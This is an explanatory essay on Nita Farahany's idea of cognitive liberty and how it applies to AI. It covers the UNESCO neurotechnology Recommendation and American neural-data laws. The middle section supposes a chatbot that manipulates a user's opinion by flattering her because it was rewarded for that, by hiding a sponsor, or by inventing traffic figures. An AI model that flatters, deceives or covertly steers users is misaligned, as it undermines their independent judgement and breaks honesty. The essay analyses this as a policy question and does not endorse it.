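Farahany's objection to neurorights suggests that she did not confine cognitive liberty to neurotechnology, and she told WBUR that it also applies to social media and addictive technologies. Her book appeared less than four months after ChatGPT's public release. In June 2023, she warned in *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, an essay for a Microsoft website, that persuasive AI-generated content could exploit people's biases and mental shortcuts.

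Some of the AI risks Farahany describes still require a brain sensor. In a podcast interview, *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals*, she imagined platforms that monitor users' brainwaves while marketing to them. At Duke she called the "closed loop" between such devices and generative AI chilling. An AI system could produce a message, measure the brain's response and adjust the next message. Protecting mental privacy addresses this fairly well, because the loop fails without the brain data.

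Farahany's Facebook example involved no brain sensor. The company altered users' timelines, which are produced by a recommender system (software that chooses what each user sees), to show more positive or more negative posts, and measured the effect on their emotions. Brain data would have made the experiment more precise but hardly more objectionable. Farahany told Nautilus that the lack of informed consent was part of the offence, but a bigger part was the sense that Facebook had toyed with people's emotions just to see whether it could make them unhappy.

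Farahany's Cognitive Futures Lab at Duke has a similarly broad scope. According to Duke Science & Society's *The Cognitive Futures Lab*, it works on research, policy and collaboration with industry, and covers AI as well as neurotechnology and neural organoids (small lab-grown clusters of brain tissue).

Magda Romanska, a professor of performing and media arts at Emerson College, extended Farahany's right to cognitive liberty to machines that read emotions. She argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Totalitarianism, and the Future of Cognitive Liberty* (The Humanist, 2025) that brain scanning requires some cooperation or force, whereas software such as Affectiva's can analyse people's faces and voices without their consent.

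Romanska's main evidence is weaker than her argument. She spent much of her childhood in a hospital in communist Poland, and she showed Anthropic's chatbot Claude a photograph of herself there. Claude's description of a solitary, guarded child who had grown up too quickly shook her. But she had already explained the photograph's context, and she kept asking Claude to elaborate. Much of what it wrote would fit almost any child who had spent years in hospital. The Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025) explains that emotion-reading systems detect surface cues, such as a furrowed brow, and label them as feelings.

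An inaccurate emotion reader can still do harm, for example if an employer passes over a worker whom the software has wrongly marked as angry. Farahany told WBUR that compulsory headsets could also make people afraid of dissident thoughts "whether or not the technology works". Calling a wrong guess a breach of mental privacy is a little odd, since it reveals nothing true about the person. Farahany's default rule avoids this problem by requiring the employer to justify the monitoring, which is harder to do with an inaccurate tool.

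Courtney Radsch, a journalist and scholar at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, was more worried about who owns the technology. In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) argues that a few companies control the devices, cloud services and models through which people increasingly read and write, so opting out is becoming impractical. Those companies profit from holding attention and predicting behaviour, and no law obliges their chatbots to act in the user's interest. Radsch does not mention Farahany, although her title resembles that of Farahany's book.

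Radsch therefore wants AI assistants and companions to owe users a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, and wants the companies that make models to be separate from those that deploy them. The duty seems the more promising remedy. Breaking up large companies would give users more choice, but smaller ones would still compete for users' attention, and flattery is an easy way to get it.

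In *Why we turn to AI systems and why cognitive integrity is at stake*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, lists cognitive liberty among several terms that it says fail to capture what is at stake when people interact with AI systems. If the complaint is about scope, it is unfair to Farahany, who has explicitly extended her version to AI. It is harder to say whether the extended right can settle a case.

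### A chatbot that changes someone's mind

Suppose a woman opposes a plan to close her local high street to cars. She discusses it with a chatbot for twenty minutes and ends up in favour. The chatbot has access only to what she types, not to her brain.

Mental privacy offers her little protection here, because she chose to share her views. It would matter more if the chatbot inferred from her messages that she was anxious and used this to time its arguments, since Farahany includes emotions in mental privacy. Freedom of thought fits the case better, because an opinion about a street is a complex thought and the absolute right covers it. The case then depends entirely on whether the chatbot manipulated her or merely persuaded her.

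The size of the effect does not settle this, because a good argument may change more minds than a trick. Bublitz and Merkel's distinction between direct interventions in the brain and influences that a person can perceive does not settle it either, since she read every word.

Farahany told Carnegie Council that her book draws the line in a different place from some other writers. Her remarks elsewhere suggest three possible signs of manipulation, which are exploiting biases, intending to manipulate, and causing harm. Each has problems in this case. Anyone who tells a moving story about a child hit by a car is exploiting a bias. A test based on intent would cover a developer whom a campaign group had paid to promote the plan, but not a chatbot that learned to flatter users because they rewarded it, and that swayed the user without anyone planning it. A test based on harm would require someone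 to decide that the user's new opinion was bad for her, and freedom of thought exists largely to stop governments from making that kind of decision.

A better test may be whether the influence depends on her not knowing about it. If she learned that the chatbot had a hidden sponsor or had made up its traffic figures, its case would be much weaker, but a sound argument would still be convincing after the same disclosure. This test is also imperfect, because flattery can work on people who know they are being flattered, but a regulator could at least enforce it.

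Radsch's duty of loyalty would cover the case of the hidden sponsor more simply, because the chatbot was serving someone else. It could also cover careless design, which a test of intent would miss. It is less useful against a developer who sincerely believes that car-free streets are good for everyone and builds a chatbot to promote that view.

Mental self-determination complicates any ban on persuasive chatbots, because the woman may have wanted one to challenge her views and the ban would take that choice away. Lawrence's worry about *Lochner* applies here, because the company would probably be the first to defend her freedom in court. Legislators could apply Farahany's right if the chatbot lies to her, conceals a sponsor or experiments on her in secret. If it is merely charming and slightly slanted, they would have to decide for themselves whether to prohibit it.

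## What legislators and UNESCO adopted

Farahany helped to write UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which the organisation's member states adopted in November 2025. She publicly criticised some of the other texts that followed her book, including American state laws on neural data (data about the structure, activity or function of the nervous system).

### How UNESCO wrote its Recommendation

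In November 2023 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, told the director-general to prepare a recommendation on neurotechnology within two years. UNESCO appointed 24 experts to draft it. Farahany and Hervé Chneiweiss, a French neuroscientist, co-chaired the group, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, which reproduces UNESCO's press release. Marcello Ienca, whose 2017 paper with Roberto Andorno proposed four rights for the brain and mind, was also a member.

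*UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, by UNESCO's acting head of ethics, Dafna Feinholz, set out the timetable. The experts first met in April 2024, consulted governments and the public in June and July, and finished a first draft in August. Governments had until the end of the year to comment. From 12 to 16 May 2025, about 160 experts from some 80 countries negotiated the text. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) reported that they agreed on it unanimously. Although a co-chair can do a lot to shape a first draft, governments decided the final text.

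UNESCO announced the Recommendation's adoption on 5 November, but *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure the UK National Commission for UNESCO wrote with its Canadian and German counterparts, gives the date as 11 November. The dates may differ because delegates voted first in committee and then in plenary. The text took effect on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025).

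### What changed in the negotiation

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) lists cognitive liberty among its principles in paragraph 39, but does not explain the term in its section of definitions. The same list includes self-determination, freedom of thought and privacy as separate items, although Farahany treats these as the parts of cognitive liberty. The list was therefore probably not based closely on her book.

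The draft's headings are closer to Farahany's version of cognitive liberty. One pairs self-determination with freedom of thought, and the next covers mental privacy, so together they name all three parts of the right as she defines it. The negotiators changed both headings.

| Passage | First draft, 2024 | After the May 2025 negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Heading on choice and thought | "Self-determination and Freedom of Thought" | "Autonomy and Freedom of Thought" |
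| Heading on data | "Protection of Neural and Cognitive Biometric Data for Mental Privacy" | Protection of neural data, indirect neural data and "Non-Neural Data Allowing Mental States Inferences" |
| What governments and companies must secure | Freedom of thought and self-determination | Autonomy and freedom of thought, with protection for "mental and physical integrity" |

In international law, self-determination usually belongs to peoples, which may be why the negotiators preferred "autonomy". If so, that is a bad sign for Farahany's plan to have the UN's Human Rights Committee extend self-determination to individuals. The heading no longer mentions mental privacy, but the text still calls for governments to protect it. The negotiators also added mental integrity to the passage on freedom of thought. That term comes from Ienca and Andorno's list, not from Farahany's three parts.

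It is less clear whether the phrase "cognitive liberty" survived in the adopted text. *UNESCO protects the last frontier*, an op-ed in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, says the text affirms cognitive liberty, but this is the writer's paraphrase. Neither the national commissions' brochure nor the summary on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, mentions the phrase. Even if it is still there, UNESCO's own promoters have not emphasized it.

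### Cognitive biometric data

The best evidence of Farahany's influence on the first draft is a different term, "cognitive biometric data", which means neural data plus other bodily data, such as eye movements or heart rate, when processed to infer mental states. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024), an article in the journal Neuron, proposed that legislators adopt this category in place of neural data alone.

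Magee and colleagues credit UNESCO's draft with introducing the term and note that Farahany and Ienca helped write that draft. The article and the draft are therefore not independent support for the idea. The idea was also not Farahany's alone, since Magee and colleagues admit that it resembles an earlier category, "mental data", which covers any data that can be processed to infer a person's mental states.

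The negotiators dropped the term but kept most of the protections attached to it. The first draft asked governments to treat cognitive biometric data as sensitive, to require explicit consent before anyone shares it, and to stop companies from requiring it in exchange for goods or services. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, found corresponding safeguards in paragraphs 85 and 86 of the adopted text. The rule about goods and services matters because consent alone may do little to protect people who need a job. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) similarly warns that treating neural data as property could make handing it over a normal condition of employment or insurance.

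The new wording may cover more than the old, because "non-neural data" could include what people write, whereas cognitive biometric data has to come from the body. But the brochure's only examples are eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance, which all come from the body.

Press coverage did not always mention the wider category. According to the summary of the Guardian article *Unesco adopts global standards on ‘wild west’ field of neurotechnology* (Down, 2025), the standards define a new category called "neural data", but Colorado and California had already defined neural data in 2024. The standards were more unusual in also protecting inferences drawn from other kinds of data.

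### Where UNESCO went further than Farahany

The adopted text would give a truck driver more right to refuse an EEG headset than Farahany would. She would let a haulage company require the headset if it kept only a fatigue score and used it only for safety. Under the Recommendation, according to a brochure from the UK National Commission for UNESCO, neurotechnology at work would be strictly voluntary. Each worker would have to opt in and could opt out at any time, and employers would have to decide on its use jointly with workers. The brochure also mentions fatigue monitoring for truck drivers as a benefit. Farahany's rule seems better here, because monitoring does little for safety if the sleepiest drivers can decline it.

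UNESCO also defines freedom of thought more broadly than Farahany, who kept her definition narrow so that the right could remain absolute. The May 2025 text, as The Sociable quotes it, says that protection from manipulation should cover both the internal processing of thoughts and "their external expression". Expression is usually subject to limits, such as defamation law, so a right that includes it is hard to keep absolute.

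The text is more cautious about enhancement than Farahany, who starts from a presumption in favor of allowing it. She would welcome its call for governments to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves. But Inside Privacy reports that it also calls on governments to prohibit enhancement that undermines dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and to issue guidance on which uses are off limits. A government could use the equal-opportunity clause to ban an effective device just because only rich people could afford it.

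The negotiated text asks governments to prohibit commercial and political uses of neurotechnology that target people while they sleep. This passage sounds the most like Farahany, who had objected to a dream experiment by the brewer Coors. She may have influenced it, but sleep researchers had publicly protested against dream advertising in 2021, so any of the 24 experts could have raised the issue. The recommended ban might not apply to a brewer who used only sounds and pictures and measured nothing about the sleeper.

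UN News (2025) describes a UNESCO recommendation as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. A driver could not sue under this one, and Horiuchi notes that it does not specify who owes which duties or what remedies people have. Inside Privacy suggests that regulators might still cite it when they enforce existing privacy laws, and says that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

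### American laws on neural data

Colorado's governor signed the first American neural data law on 17 April 2024, and California's governor signed another on 28 September. These dates come from *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity. Each state amended its general consumer privacy law, and neither state's definition of neural data mentions cognitive liberty.

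Colorado defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. The state classes it as "biological data", a type of sensitive data, so a company needs a consumer's consent before processing it. For example, if a woman in Colorado buys a meditation headband that records EEG and gives her a stress score, her recordings qualify as neural data, and she can ask the company to let her see, correct or delete what it holds.

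The definition of biological data covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. Magee and colleagues apply this limit only to non-neural data such as heart rate, while Horiuchi applies it to neural data as well. If Horiuchi is right, the woman's stress score gets no extra protection, because the company already knows who she is and is measuring how she feels. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) predicted that putting the new laws into practice would be contentious, and disputes seem likely to start with this definition.

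The Colorado Privacy Act also excludes people acting as employees, so the driver in the headset cannot use it against the haulage company. California's privacy law covers employees, but it lets people tell a business to limit how it uses their sensitive data rather than requiring opt-in consent. Johnson (2026) reported in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that in August 2026 California companies, lawmakers and unions were still fighting over rules for brain data.

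These laws protect part of the mental privacy included in Farahany's right, and the right to see one's data gives people a little of what she calls self-determination. But the laws do not protect a right to use a headset or to alter one's own brain in any other way. Because they regulate companies, they do not restrict police who want to get evidence from a suspect's brain. They also do not establish anything like an absolute freedom of thought.

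The Neuron article probably did not shape either law, because it came out five months after Colorado's governor signed the bill there and three days before California's governor signed his. Magee and colleagues complain that lobbying had narrowed Colorado's definition of biological data, which was not originally limited to data used for identification. California's law is even further from their proposal because it excludes information inferred from non-neural sources from its definition of neural data.

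In 2025, Montana added neurotechnology data to its genetic privacy law, and Connecticut added neural data to its consumer privacy law. Connecticut's definition, effective July 2026, includes only measurements of the central nervous system. The wristband that persuaded Farahany to write her book picks up signals on their way to the hand, so its data would probably qualify as neural data in Colorado and California but not in Connecticut.

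Congress has done less. Senator Chuck Schumer and two Democratic colleagues introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. According to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*, the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) arrange a report on gaps in existing law, good practice for companies and what further powers the commission needs. It would not give anyone a right over their brain data. The bill covers "related data" as well as neural data, so it is closer to Farahany's category than the state laws are. This is weak evidence of a link to her work, because by 2025 many other people were making the same argument.

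In November 2026, the federal government still relied mainly on the FTC's general power to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, as Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The FTC applies that power case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

### Yuste, Chile and the Neurorights Foundation

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, seems to have influenced these laws more than Farahany did. He told Coda Story's *Who owns the rights to your brain?* that he had lain awake worrying about methods that could decode brain activity and manipulate perception, and decided that someone had to regulate them. He began working with Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer who said that an hour's conversation with Yuste had transformed his view of the century's human rights problems.

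Their Neurorights Foundation had its first big success in Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021, two years before *The Battle for Your Brain* came out. The foundation lobbied for the amendment, which requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and psychological integrity. It also requires legislators to protect brain activity in particular, along with the information that comes from it. The foundation later backed the Colorado and California bills. All three texts single out the brain or nervous system, an approach Farahany rejects.

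Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, then took the American company Emotiv to court over an EEG headset he had bought from it. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, describes the case in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). Girardi chose the free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after users closed their accounts, and its privacy policy allowed it to share them for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that the company had violated his constitutional rights and had to delete the data.

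The Emotiv case is the clearest example of anyone enforcing part of what Farahany calls cognitive liberty, though Girardi and Yuste contributed more to it than she did. It involved two parts of her right. Emotiv's power to keep and share the recordings affected Girardi's mental privacy, and charging him to see them limited his access to information about his own brain. Deleting the recordings solved the privacy problem but did not give him access to them.

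### Is neural data the wrong thing to regulate?

Horiuchi gives the example of an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The applicant may lose the job whether the score comes from a wearable brain sensor or from software that bases it on the applicant's writing and old online posts, but a neural data law helps only if the score came from the sensor.

The second version does not require very good technology. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's self-reported scores on a personality test, so they accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in those scores. Such estimates are a poor basis for rejecting anyone, but an employer might still use them.

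By late 2026 this criticism was common. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argued that protecting neural data is not enough. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, a World Economic Forum article with almost the same title as the Neuron paper, called for protection against inferences about mental states, whatever technology is used to make them. Their argument is sound, although Thomas Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, and so has a commercial reason to prefer laws that do not single out his product.

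Farahany would widen the category to cognitive biometric data, which covers inferences from any bodily sensor, so a company could not escape the law by replacing an EEG headset with an eye tracker. Critics may object that nobody will know where such a broad category ends. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on identification already face similar uncertainty, and that regulators can publish guidance on doubtful cases. This is fair, but their category still would not help the applicant whose old posts an employer has analysed, because posts do not come from a biosensor. UNESCO's final wording might help the applicant, but only by covering almost anything from which someone could guess at a state of mind, including the contents of a shopping basket.

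Muñoz would regulate neural data according to its use, partly out of concern for neuroscientists, who have to collect and share recordings under definitions that differ from state to state. But Girardi complained that Emotiv had kept his data and could share it, not that anyone had already used it against him. Rules that cover only use might have come too late for him, since people have the most control over their data before they hand it over.

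The narrow category also has advantages. A company knows whether it sells a brain sensor, and neural recording can be more invasive or harder to avoid than other monitoring. Horiuchi therefore proposes a compromise in which the same basic duties apply to any technology that attributes a mental state to an identifiable person. The strictest of these duties would apply when the result is used to decide who gets a job, whatever the source of the data, and implants would carry extra duties. Horiuchi avoids the term "mental data" because it might lead institutions to treat an unreliable guess as a fact about someone's mind.

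Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from the ban. A haulage company may therefore use a camera to detect whether a driver is falling asleep, but not whether the driver is angry. The ban does not stop the company from analysing the driver's emails for signs of anger.
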